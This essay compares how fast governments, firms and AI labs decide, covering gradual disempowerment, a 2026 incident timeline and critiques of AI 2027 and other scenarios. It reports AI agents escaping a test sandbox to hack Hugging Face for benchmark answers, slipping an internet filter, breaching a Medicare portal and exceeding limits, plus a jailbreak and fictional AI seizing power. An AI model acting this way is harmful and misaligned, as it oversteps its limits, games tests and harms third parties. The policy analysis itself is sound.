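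Computing power would be scarce as well. Patel thinks Google could sensibly spend $100 billion a year on running mega-Sundar alone. One reader estimated that all the AI clusters in the US could run the equivalent of tens of millions of workers, far fewer than Patel's picture seems to need. On a fixed budget, two agents finish a job sooner than one, but each gets half the computing power and they use some of it to talk to each other. The reader expected firms to run short of money before they ran short of time, and so to choose one slower agent fairly often.

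Shareholders are in the worst position, because the AIs inside the firm would know everything while the owners would still know what Patel describes as "roughly nothing". A board could approve mega-Sundar's plans within the hour, but if its members didn't understand them, they would be delegating the decision to the AI.

Another reader asked whether science would be better off if every scientist of the past 400 years had been Isaac Newton. If every firm copied the best model, competition would have little variety to select from. The same worry applies inside a firm. Disagreement is part of what slows a company down, but it sometimes catches mistakes, and 30,000 managers with the same judgement would all make the same mistakes at the same time.

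In the podcast episode *Gwern Branwen*, Gwern predicted a less extreme arrangement, in which human executives would oversee a firm of AIs. He expected automation to start with the lowest-ranking workers, because people find that easier to accept, and work its way up. He said such firms could copy whole departments, vary them at random and keep the ones that performed best. But the firm would still have to wait for its executives to read and argue. If that takes up 5% of the time a decision needs today, the firm can't decide more than 20 times faster.

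In existing companies, people probably account for much more than 5%. According to Empiricrafting's *The Consensus Bottleneck*, code that somebody could write and ship in a day may take months to deploy because it needs broad agreement. The post predicts that large firms probably won't stop requiring such agreement, and that new firms will take over much of their business by sending AI agents to meetings in place of managers or by letting individual managers decide alone.

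### How competition removes people from decisions

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this kind of competition could lead people to lose control of their institutions even if no AI plotted anything and each one did what its employer asked. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, by contrast, Agent-5 wins officials' trust so that it can take power.

Kulveit and colleagues begin with why institutions serve people. People influence institutions by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and institutions can't function without them. Labour has received around 60% of American GDP for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP. Governments need taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, and have to keep most of them reasonably content. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more than elections, though it is easy to overlook because nobody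 has seen a society without it.

AI weakens dependence on people in firms first. Suppose two retailers use the same AI to set prices, but one requires a manager to approve every change, which takes a day. The other changes its prices every hour, so it can respond 24 times while its competitor responds once. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that insist on strict human oversight to fall behind, perhaps so far that they fail. An owner who prefers human judgement has to give it up or lose customers to an owner without that preference.

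Trade between firms also pushes them to act faster. In a 2023 paper that Kulveit and colleagues quote, Critch and Russell describe a "production web" of automated companies that prefer to trade with each other because the deals go through faster. A company that still sends its contracts to a human lawyer would lose suppliers as well as customers.

As AI does more of the work, less of the economy's income goes to workers, and companies have less reason to make what people want. States face pressure from rival states, since a country that relies on people for defence and economic planning may fall behind one that relies on AI. AI administrators work around the clock and can put new regulations into effect almost instantly. A government funded by taxes on AI profits needs its citizens less, much as governments with large oil incomes do today. If its police and soldiers are also automated, it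 has no human officers or troops who could refuse an order.

Elections might continue throughout, but politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and even what the existing law is. The time a legislature takes to make a decision could fall from years to days. In the milder outcome, people stay rich and safe but have little influence. In the worse one, AI systems outbid them for land and energy, and they struggle to afford necessities.

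The pressure to hand over a decision depends on how often it comes up. The retailer changes its prices constantly, so it loses sales with every delay, but a company that considers one large merger a year loses little if its directors argue about it for a week. People could therefore keep the rare, serious decisions and hand over the rest, but thousands of small automated decisions, along with an AI's summary, would then determine which options reached the directors.

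To find out whether firms and states are handing decisions to AI, Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, how much money AI systems spend unsupervised, and how complex legislation has become. Companies could report the first two fairly easily if a law required it.

### Whether anything would stop it

People might notice what was happening and agree to stop it, or one institution might restrain another, as when states regulate markets. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions can also influence each other in harmful ways. Tobacco companies used their money for decades to sway governments and public opinion, and companies that profit from replacing people with AI could do the same.

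They also think that a remedy in one area can create a weakness in another. If AI took most jobs, a government could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income, as it does in *Plan A*. Citizens would then depend on the state for their income, but the state would no longer depend on them for taxes. The point is sound but may not be decisive, because pensioners in many countries already live largely on public money, and politicians are careful not to annoy them because they vote. The argument holds only if votes also lose their influence.

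A law could require a person to approve important decisions. Kulveit and colleagues support such rules but expect them to serve mostly as stopgaps, because the more money a rule costs companies, the harder they will try to get around it. Countries without the rule would also grow faster. Even when everyone obeys the law, human approval can be ineffective. A study of government policies that require staff to oversee algorithms found that the staff often couldn't do it, so the policies made faulty systems look legitimate.

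Another of their proposals is to keep the speed and give people AI delegates that represent their interests faithfully and work fast enough to keep up with the other AIs. This might solve the retailer's problem if the manager's delegate could approve a price in a second. But she would have to trust the delegate to act in her interests, and she couldn't check many of its decisions without slowing everything down again. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment.

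Governments could reduce competition between states. In *Plan A*, the US and China raise the ceiling on AI capabilities at the same rate, so neither has to automate its government for fear of the other. This wouldn't help the retailer, which competes with nearby stores.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) questions another assumption in accounts of gradual disempowerment, including those by Kulveit and colleagues and by Kasirzadeh: that AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose their influence. The assumption does need a defence, because chip factories, power grids and investors all depend on a society that works reasonably well, and one in which most people were losing their incomes might not. But to stop people losing their influence, a crash would have to come before firms had handed over most of their decisions, since afterwards few people might remember how to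 make them.

### Why the state may be late

In their account of the economy, Kulveit and colleagues describe regulators who can't keep up with AI, but in their account of the state, AI administrators regulate almost instantly. Presumably governments automate later than firms do, though the paper doesn't explain why. Forethought's *The AI Adoption Gap* gives several reasons for the US federal government's delay in adopting AI.

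In a late 2024 survey of 839 people who make technology decisions in government, education, health care and non-profit organisations, only 12% said their organisation had adopted generative AI. Between 2017 and 2023, the share of job adverts that were for AI jobs rose from 0.5% to 2% in the private sector but stayed at around 0.25% in the public sector. These figures are now old, and the gap between the sectors may have changed.

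Security rules and purchasing explain much of the delay. The General Services Administration, which runs much of the government's purchasing, reportedly wanted to use Cursor, a popular AI code editor, but switched to another product because Cursor had no plans to go through the government's long and costly security authorisation. Old computer systems add to the delay. The Department of Government Efficiency wanted a tool to help it navigate the same agency's main portal, but *Wired* reported that somebody would first have to map and describe every database by hand, which could take years. Hiring is also difficult because private employers advertise AI jobs at salaries about 50% higher than the government does.

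An AI as good as a skilled engineer could map a government agency's databases and do much of the work of the engineers the agency can't afford to hire. But it can start only once the agency has bought it and given it access to the data, and security rules hinder both steps. The government can change those rules, and Forethought suggests letting every agency accept a security authorisation that another agency has already granted.

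Officials' incentives would be harder to change. A civil servant who tries a new system risks blame if it fails and gains little if it works. Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition forces companies to adopt AI, because those that are slow to do so lose customers. An agency has no customers to lose, and although its country might fall behind a rival, officials would feel the effects much later than a company feels a bad quarter. Meanwhile, at a progress multiplier of 10, an agency that always uses models a year behind the laboratory's best is ten years of research behind.

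Forethought warns that a government that delays adopting AI may later do so in a panic. The President might demand rapid modernisation after foreign hackers break into federal systems, or after a terrorist attack succeeds because an agency acted too slowly. Agencies would then skip tests and security checks, and their staff would have little experience with the technology. By then the models would be more capable and more dangerous, and perhaps only one or two companies would sell them. Officials in the race ending of *AI 2027* rush in much the same way.

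Forethought therefore wants agencies to start early with low-risk uses and build their own expertise. It also suggests that people outside government assemble teams of AI experts whom agencies could borrow in an emergency, and that agencies keep staff who can take over if an automated system fails.

One reader thought this was the wrong priority. He argued that the government lacks the will to regulate AI rather than the competence, and that officials who rely on AI systems will be even less willing to restrict them. The writer replied that good regulation needs both, and that a government without AI of its own would leave oversight to the companies. Dependence would also be worse for an agency with a single supplier and no experts than for one with a choice of suppliers. The reader's worry is still serious, because an agency that can't do its work without a product is badly placed to decide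 whether to ban it.

### Who speeds up first

Adoption is also uneven inside the government. The Defense Department accounts for 70–90% of federal AI contracts but has accounted for less than half of federal spending on information technology. By August 2023, federal agencies had committed $675 million to AI contracts, about $118 million of it outside the Defense Department. If that pattern lasts, the armed forces will make decisions at machine speed long before the regulators and courts that are supposed to restrain them. Kulveit and colleagues have most reason to fear a sequence close to this one, because soldiers who can refuse an order are one of the things that tie a state to its people.

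Hanson describes his fast institutions in far more detail than the others do, down to the pipes that cool the cities, and he is the least worried about them. He thinks that ems would mostly find their lives worth living. Even so, his list of the em economy's likely market failures includes ems that run too fast. He may be thinking of rivals who each pay for more speed to get ahead, so that both spend more and neither gains an advantage.

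## How fast governments and AI companies acted in 2026

Hanson's kilo-ems and Patel's automated Google are imaginary, but in 2026 governments and companies had to respond to real incidents involving advanced AI. The table gives the number of days from each incident to its disclosure, the first official step and a binding decision. If no government has made a binding decision, the last count runs to 4 December 2026. The last two rows cover older emergencies in which the US Congress moved quickly.

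| Incident | Day 0 | Disclosure | First official step | Binding decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 (launch) | Day 2: Amazon tells the White House | Day 3: ultimatum to Anthropic | Day 3: export controls |
| Breach of Australia's Medicare portal | 18 June 2026 | Day 84: OpenAI tells the government | Day 110 at the latest: parliamentary hearing | None by day 169 |
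| Attack on Hugging Face | 11 July 2026 | Day 5: Hugging Face; day 10: OpenAI | Day 12: bill in the House; day 60: Senate inquiry | None by day 146 |
| Agent gets round internet limits at OpenAI | 20 September 2026 | Day 5 at the latest | None specific to this incident | Day 5 at the latest, by the company itself |
| Collapse of Lehman Brothers | 15 September 2008 | Day 0 | Day 5: the Treasury sends Congress a draft law | Day 18: bank rescue |
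| COVID-19 in the US | 20 January 2020 (first confirmed case) | Day 1 | Day 11: public health emergency | Day 67: CARES Act, after two smaller laws |

These governments all ran their procedures with ordinary staff and software, so the dates can't establish how fast an agency would act if advanced AI drafted its orders and checked its evidence. The dates are more useful for finding out what officials were waiting for. The 2026 cases are also a biased sample because they leave out undisclosed incidents.

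### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June as a public version of Mythos, a family of models it considered too good at hacking for general release. Fable came with extra safeguards. Three days later Anthropic took it offline on government orders, after a warning from Amazon, one of its largest investors.

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) traces the order to Thursday 11 June. Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on a White House call about something else. Officials referred him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and the two spoke the same day. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

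On Friday officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, and at 1 p.m. they gave it 90 minutes to do so. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 without government approval. Anthropic had no way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone by about 10 p.m. The government issued the order roughly a day after it learned of the problem.

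Lutnick could act this fast because he used existing export powers, which required no vote. The National Security Agency was also pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out, according to a Washington Post report cited by Herrera and Nolan. Yet a source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government about the launch several times beforehand and nobody had objected.

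The order may have been a mistake. The letter gave no details of the danger, and Anthropic said the jailbreak exposed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report, told Axios that the response seemed "way out of line" with its contents. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter stood "on very shaky legal ground". But a source familiar with the government's thinking said Anthropic had been overconfident and should have fixed the flaw or paused access. A few more days of testing might have shown who was right.

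Lifting the order took much longer than imposing it. Anthropic's technical staff reached Washington on 14 June, and by 16 June the talks were stuck. On 26 June the Commerce Department let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again, Fortune (2026) reported. The department dropped the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after the letter, and Anthropic restored Fable the next day. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the company promised in return to let federal authorities test future models before release. It isn't clear what else Anthropic changed, so it is hard to say how much of the 18 days was spent on technical work and how much on bargaining.

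A government request can work almost as fast as an order when a company has just seen a rival lose its best product. OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 only to a small set of approved customers because officials asked it to, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

The Commerce Department acted more slowly on chip smuggling. On 29 October the New York Times reported that American intelligence officials considered a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and a big Nvidia customer, to be a Chinese intelligence asset. Commerce put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist 25 days later, on 23 November, once the matter had become a scandal. But *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the department's agents had already spent months investigating the company for suspected smuggling before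 the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. The decision therefore took about a year or more from when the department learned of the problem.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill, with their usual safety filters turned off. The models used a previously unknown flaw to get out of the test environment and onto the internet. They guessed that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data, might hold the answers, and broke into its production database to get them. OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the benchmark.

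Hugging Face stopped the attack two days after detecting it, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. Its security team used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, switching to an open model on its own computers when the filters of leading commercial models blocked the work. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI said on 21 July that its own models were responsible.

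The full account took another five weeks. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI published 37 pages on 26 August and that the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published 91 pages of their own the same day. The reports came 46 days after the attack, even though OpenAI had some of the world's best AI and a strong interest in finishing. This is some evidence that good tools alone don't make an investigation quick, though OpenAI also had an interest in choosing its words carefully, which may have slowed publication.

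Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful AI systems. The bill was still in committee on 26 November, 126 days after its introduction, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Unless the sponsors already had a text, drafting took two days at most, so an AI that wrote bills instantly would have saved very little of the total time.

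The bill might not have covered the attack that prompted it. It applies to systems offered to outsiders and to incidents outside structured testing, but the attack involved an unreleased model and began during a test. The drafters might have noticed the gap if they had taken more time.

The Senate took longer to start asking questions. Josh Hawley, who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, wrote to OpenAI on 9 September with 16 questions and a deadline of 1 October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*. That was 50 days after OpenAI's disclosure, though Congress is usually in recess in August. The letter isn't a subpoena and doesn't bind the company. Congress moves faster in *AI 2027*, where it issues subpoenas within a month of the leak.

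An official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the FTC was also investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories. Axios reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, so it doesn't belong in the table as a response to the attack. The FTC can force companies to hand over documents, but its inquiries often last years.

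### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI made several binding decisions about its own operations while the government was still asking questions. According to its technical report, it concluded on 20 July that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, and it told the public the next day. It also shut off the unreleased model involved. On 18 August it announced that it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*.

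OpenAI announced the pause 29 days after it knew what had happened. The pause may have started earlier, but OpenAI still took weeks to restrict its most valuable work, while Lutnick took one day to restrict a company he didn't run.

OpenAI was faster the next time. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past a filter on internet addresses and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, and by 25 September it had said it would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. The Associated Press (AP) instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed American government websites. If AP is right, the company took much longer than five days to react.

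At the end of September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model didn't reliably stay within the limits it was given in internal tests. Postponing a release is probably easier for executives than stopping research, since the company can keep using the model. OpenAI seems to have done both. In *AI 2027*, neither the company nor its government does both before the committee vote.

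### The Medicare portal

On 18 June, or 19 June in Australia, an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told the government on 10 September, 84 days later. Its review found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

OpenAI has said it learned of the breach only in August, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The company therefore knew for 10 to 40 days before telling the Australians, who could not have reacted until then. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have acknowledged to the Australian parliament that they can currently choose whether to report such a breach, and both said they would welcome a law requiring it.

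The government caused some of the delay. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) used emails and text messages to reconstruct who knew what, and found that news of the breach took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office.

After that, Australia moved fairly quickly. Parliament had set up a joint committee on AI in August, before the government knew of the breach, so the committee was already in place to hold a hearing. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to the committee and described new safeguards (White, *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*, 6 October). Six days after the hearing, the committee sent Prime Minister Anthony Albanese its early advice, which included placing independent experts inside leading AI companies and giving security agencies early access to new models. Xinhua's *Australian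 inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) dates the letter to the night of 12 October.

On 10 November Albanese accepted every recommendation of a separate rapid review. He promised an AI regulator with the power to impose significant penalties, and a duty on companies to report misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents. These promises came 61 days after OpenAI's call, but they aren't binding yet because the government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027. The binding decision will come at least 113 days after the government learned of the breach, and probably much later.

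### The White House accord

On 12 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for the industry to slow down. Seventeen days later, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on AI safety. The accord is not legally binding. It relies largely on voluntary measures, such as internal and external auditors, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), and Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself.

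The AI accord had no deadlines until 65 days after it was signed. On 3 December the administration's AI task force met the companies, which agreed to form internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Even if every company meets the first deadline, three months will have passed between signing the accord and hiring an auditor, though any large firm could hire one in a few weeks.

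When Anthropic promised in September to let independent evaluators work inside the company with employee-level access, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged that his company would do the same. On 16 November, 65 days after his pledge, OpenAI signed binding agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praised the choice of evaluators but argued that the terms fall short of the pledge. Apollo, for example, gets a team of six for four months and access to selected models and data. If he is right, OpenAI took over two months to fulfil part of a pledge that Altman had made in a day.

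### Congress after the midterms

By 16 September, the window for Congress to act before the November elections was "essentially shut", according to *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Democrats won both chambers from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Bills that haven't passed by then lapse, including the Kill Switch Act, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

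*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The strictest, the SAFE AI Act, is a draft from two Democrats and a Republican. It would let the regulator limit how fast a company's models improve, in effect a domestic version of the slowdown in *Plan A*. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately, but most other measures would start only after 18 months.

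If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in March 2027, most of it would apply from September 2028. At a progress multiplier of 10, that wait alone would span

18 months × 10 = 180 months,

or fifteen years of research at the old pace. Much of the 18 months is there so that the regulator can hire people and write standards, and AI could help with both. The emergency power is better suited to a fast laboratory because it doesn't depend on the standards being ready.

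Disagreements within Congress are a separate obstacle. AP reported on 4 December that members hadn't agreed on whether federal rules should override state laws or whether the Senate needs a new AI committee. Some incoming House committee leaders are lobbying against a special AI panel because it would take work away from their own committees, according to Lau and colleagues. A new House caucus on AI safety intends to act as a rapid-response body when AI systems malfunction, but it can only advise.

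Congress's record gives little reason to expect action on AI. In 2024 a bipartisan Senate group recommended spending at least $32 billion on AI over three years, and Congress did little about it, according to AP's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026). Trump also dislikes anything that might hold the industry back, and the Democrats' new majorities are well short of the two-thirds of both chambers needed to override a veto.

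### Laws that took years

The European Union's AI Act illustrates the slow lawmaking that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes. The European Commission proposed it on 21 April 2021. ChatGPT came out 19 months later, during negotiations, and lawmakers had to add rules for general-purpose models, which the proposal had barely considered. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, more than five years after its proposal.

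The EU was much faster at postponing its rules. The Commission proposed delaying the duties on high-risk systems in November 2025, and the change took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before those duties were due to start. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the duties now apply from December 2027 and August 2028. The change took about eight months, which is quick for European legislation, and the wish to avoid a fixed deadline seems to have helped.

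American states act faster than the EU, but most of the delay still comes after the legislature votes. New York's RAISE Act requires developers of the most powerful models to publish safety plans and report incidents. Lawmakers introduced it in March 2025 and passed it in June. The governor signed it in December after negotiating changes, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has a law requiring audits of AI developers, but the audits don't start until 2028.

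California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act was signed in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), the state was still deciding how to implement it in November 2026, and its choices could affect rules elsewhere. The signing date of a law like this is a poor guide to when a laboratory has to change anything.

### Congress in a hurry

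Lehman Brothers, an investment bank, filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008. Five days later the Treasury sent Congress a three-page draft law that would give it $700 billion to buy bad assets from banks. The House rejected a longer version on 29 September, and the Dow Jones fell 778 points that day. The Senate passed a revised bill on 1 October. The House approved it and President Bush signed it on 3 October, 18 days after the bankruptcy.

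Congress acted fast by leaving the main decision to the Treasury. The law gave the department wide discretion, and on 14 October the Treasury announced that it would put the money into bank shares instead of bad assets.

The CARES Act of 2020 was even quicker by one measure. Senate Republicans introduced it on 19 March, the Senate passed it 96 to 0 on 25 March, and President Trump signed it on 27 March, two weeks after he had declared a national emergency. It provided about $2.2 trillion, including payments to most households. But the law came 67 days after the first confirmed American case, and for much of that time Congress had plenty of information but little sense of danger.

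In both emergencies, companies and households were mostly asking for money, and the president wanted a law. An AI law would restrict some of the country's most valuable firms over the objections of a president who thinks they need freedom to compete with China. The precedents show that a legislature of several hundred people can pass an enormous bill in two or three weeks without help from AI, but not that it would do so after a hacking incident with no deaths, and in 2026 it didn't. The precedents are much closer to the unemployment crisis in Citrini Research's memo, where the workers also need money.

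### How *AI 2027* is doing

Early in 2026 the AI Futures Project compared its predictions for 2025 with what had happened. On the quantities it could measure, progress ran at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, and the group later put the figure at about 75%. The percentages summarise measures such as benchmark scores, computing power and company revenue. They do not cover government behaviour, and could hardly have done so for 2025, because the first notable government step in the scenario is the Defense Department's purchases in late 2026.

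The pace still matters for governments, because it sets how much time they have. *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, and its committee votes 30 months later, in October 2027. At 75% of the pace those 30 months become

30 / 0.75 = 40 months,

which puts the vote in August 2028. At 65% they become about 46 months, and the vote falls in February 2029, under a new president. This assumes that the ratio holds, which the AI Futures Project itself no longer seems to expect, given its November post about an intelligence explosion in 2027.

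The US government did more about AI in 2026 than *AI 2027* depicts. In the scenario, Washington slowly buys some AI that year, whereas the real administration forced a model off the market, negotiated its return and signed an accord with six companies. One reason is that real companies released or disclosed dangerous models earlier than the fictional OpenBrain does, which gave officials something to react to. Congress has so far done about as little as it does in the scenario. The scenario's first dated presidential decisions come in February 2027, so it is too early to assess them.

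## Which limits the authors argue for and which they assume

Most of the dates in the scenarios are still in the future, so nobody can yet check whether governments will be as slow as depicted. But readers can already check the reasons given for the delays. This section treats a delay as argued for if its stated cause would still hold once the institution had AI as good as the laboratory's, and as assumed if the author gives no cause.

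The table applies this test to ten cases. Several authors give no dates, so some of the times are rough.

| Case | Fastest to decide | Slowest to decide | Time per decision (fast; slow) | Cause given for the delay | Does the slow side have advanced AI? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* up to October | OpenBrain's executives | Congress | A week; about three months | Division, deference to the President, secrecy, "too slow" | Only the public model | Mixed |
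| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | The President, merging AI companies | The US and China, agreeing a treaty | A month; five months or more | Distrust, fear of looking weak | Yes | Reasoned |
| *AI 2027*, race ending | The President, refusing a pause | The US and China, ending their arms race | One meeting; about a year | The AI prefers to move carefully | Yes, but it isn't loyal to them | Reasoned |
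| Three rival companies | The President, ordering a shutdown | Congress | Three weeks; two months | Some members still need persuading | Not stated | Reasoned |
| *AI 2040: Plan A* | The US and China, signing a deal | The same governments, permitting superintelligence | Perhaps a year; five years or more | Time to make superintelligence safe | Yes | Delay reasoned, speed assumed |
| Citrini Research's memo | Companies copying a rival's product | Congress | Weeks; nine months or more | Partisan conflict, falling revenue, past lateness | It could buy it | Mixed |
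| *AI as Normal Technology* | Regulators suspending a permit | Factories, hospitals, air traffic control | Three weeks; decades | Dangerous mistakes, reorganisation, unwritten knowledge | Adopting it is the slow decision | Mostly reasoned |
| *The Age of Em* | Rulers who run at high speed | Cities divided between clans | Hours; no figure | Clans defend rules that benefit them | Yes, they are ems | Reasoned |
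| Patel's automated firm | A chief executive copied in software | Customers | Overnight; no figure | Plans need a test in the market | Not stated | Reasoned |
| *Gradual Disempowerment* | Automated firms | Regulators | No figures | None | Not at first | Habit |

The authors tend to explain a delay when the institution causing it has strong AI. In the slowdown ending the President has a superhuman adviser, so Kokotajlo and colleagues had to explain why a treaty would still take months. The unexplained delays mostly involve officials who could use AI and don't, such as the White House staff in the summer of 2027 or the legislators in Citrini Research's memo. Authors who don't imagine officials using AI may not notice that they need to explain why those officials are slow.

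### Verdicts a reader might dispute

Congress in *AI 2027* passes the test fairly easily, because better AI wouldn't change its divisions or its deference to the President. The White House does less well, because its staff know about Agent-3 but don't seem to use it even for drafting. The President's distrust of the AIs might explain this, but in the same month he voices it, the White House gives allied governments access to copies of them.

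Partisan conflict can't by itself explain why Citrini Research's scenario goes nine months without a law, because it didn't prevent temporary aid in 2020. It is still a good reason for delay, and software can't remove it.

In *Plan A*, fear explains part of why the American government moves so fast. The rest comes from the premise that America makes only good decisions, which the AI Futures Project states openly. That premise is reasonable in a recommendation, but it isn't evidence that a president could do all this in a year.

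The race ending argues for its limit only in a narrow sense. Officials could settle with China sooner, but the AI that advises them is in no hurry and wants to keep their trust. This is a clear cause of delay, and AI help doesn't remove it because the AI is the cause. But it tells us little about how quickly officials would act with an honest adviser.

Kulveit and colleagues get the worst verdict in the table because they assume their claim without defending it, but the claim is probably true. Forethought gives the reasons they leave out, and at least one of these, officials' fear of blame, doesn't depend on how good the AI is.

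### Bostrom's three speeds

Authors often cite *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, to support the claim that institutions are slow. The book distinguishes three speeds of takeoff, the climb from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, which gives politics time to adapt. A fast one takes minutes, hours or days, so people have almost no chance to deliberate and the outcome depends on what they prepared beforehand. A moderate one takes months or years, so people can respond but have to rely on existing political systems because they don't have time to build new ones.

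Bostrom also gave a formula for the speed of the climb:

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance.

In Bostrom's formula, optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. Progress can accelerate when the AI begins to supply the effort. Bostrom gave no similar formula for politics. His three cases vary how fast the AI improves but keep institutions at their usual pace.

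This simplification does no harm at the extremes. No committee of people could meet, argue and vote during a takeoff that lasts an hour, and even a sluggish parliament can act within fifty years. But most of the scenarios here describe something closer to a moderate takeoff, where the speed of institutions could decide the outcome. Suppose that AI made them seven times faster, roughly the generous estimate from the Pfizer vaccine review. A takeoff of nine months would then give them as much room to decide as

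9 months × 7 = 63 months

gives them today. That is about how long the European Union took to get from proposing its AI Act to enforcing the rules on general-purpose models. Bostrom's claim that nobody could build new institutions in a moderate takeoff is therefore only as strong as the assumption that officials work as they do now.

### A careful model and one sentence about institutions

Economists have since made the first half of Bostrom's picture much more precise. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI progress would keep accelerating even if companies added no staff or computing power. Their condition, with rough estimates filled in, is

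1 × 6.5 × *r* > 1.

The 1 is the return to research, because algorithms have improved about as fast as research effort has grown. The 6.5 is how many points a model gains on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many tests, when algorithms become about 2.7 times as efficient. The unknown *r* is how much each extra point raises research effort, and it must exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%.

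Anthropic's engineers estimated that AI had made them four times as productive over a period in which the company's models gained 16 points, or about 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think this estimate is very likely too high, which would put the true figure further below the threshold, but they also think the true figure has been rising. If they are right, governments have more time than in *AI 2027*, at least for now.

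Institutions get far less attention. In a list of possible consequences, Cunningham and colleagues write that regulators, democratic procedures and legal systems "might lag behind", citing Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) and Bostrom. They offer no mechanism, estimate or example. Ord's book argues that humanity's power has grown faster than its wisdom, and that politicians neglect distant dangers partly because they think in terms of the next election. This helps explain why governments might ignore a problem, but not how long they take to act once they start paying attention.

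The omission doesn't weaken the paper, which is about the speed of AI research. But readers who follow the citations will find little argument that institutions with advanced AI would still be slow.

Cunningham and colleagues also think political and social barriers could stop an acceleration altogether. They cite at least 20 American data-centre projects that companies cancelled in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition. Institutions that might lag behind an acceleration could also stop it, because blocking something usually takes less agreement than managing it. A county can refuse a permit on its own, but a national programme for displaced workers needs a majority in both chambers.

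### Growth that people can't feel

One likely source of habit is that people underestimate exponential growth. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), Wagenaar and Sagaria asked people to continue a short series of numbers by intuition. One series, presented as a pollution index, ran 3, 7, 20, 55, 148 over five years. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so five years later the index should be about 22,000. In tasks like this, it wasn't unusual for two-thirds of participants to give less than a tenth of the right answer. Explaining exponential growth to them beforehand didn't help.

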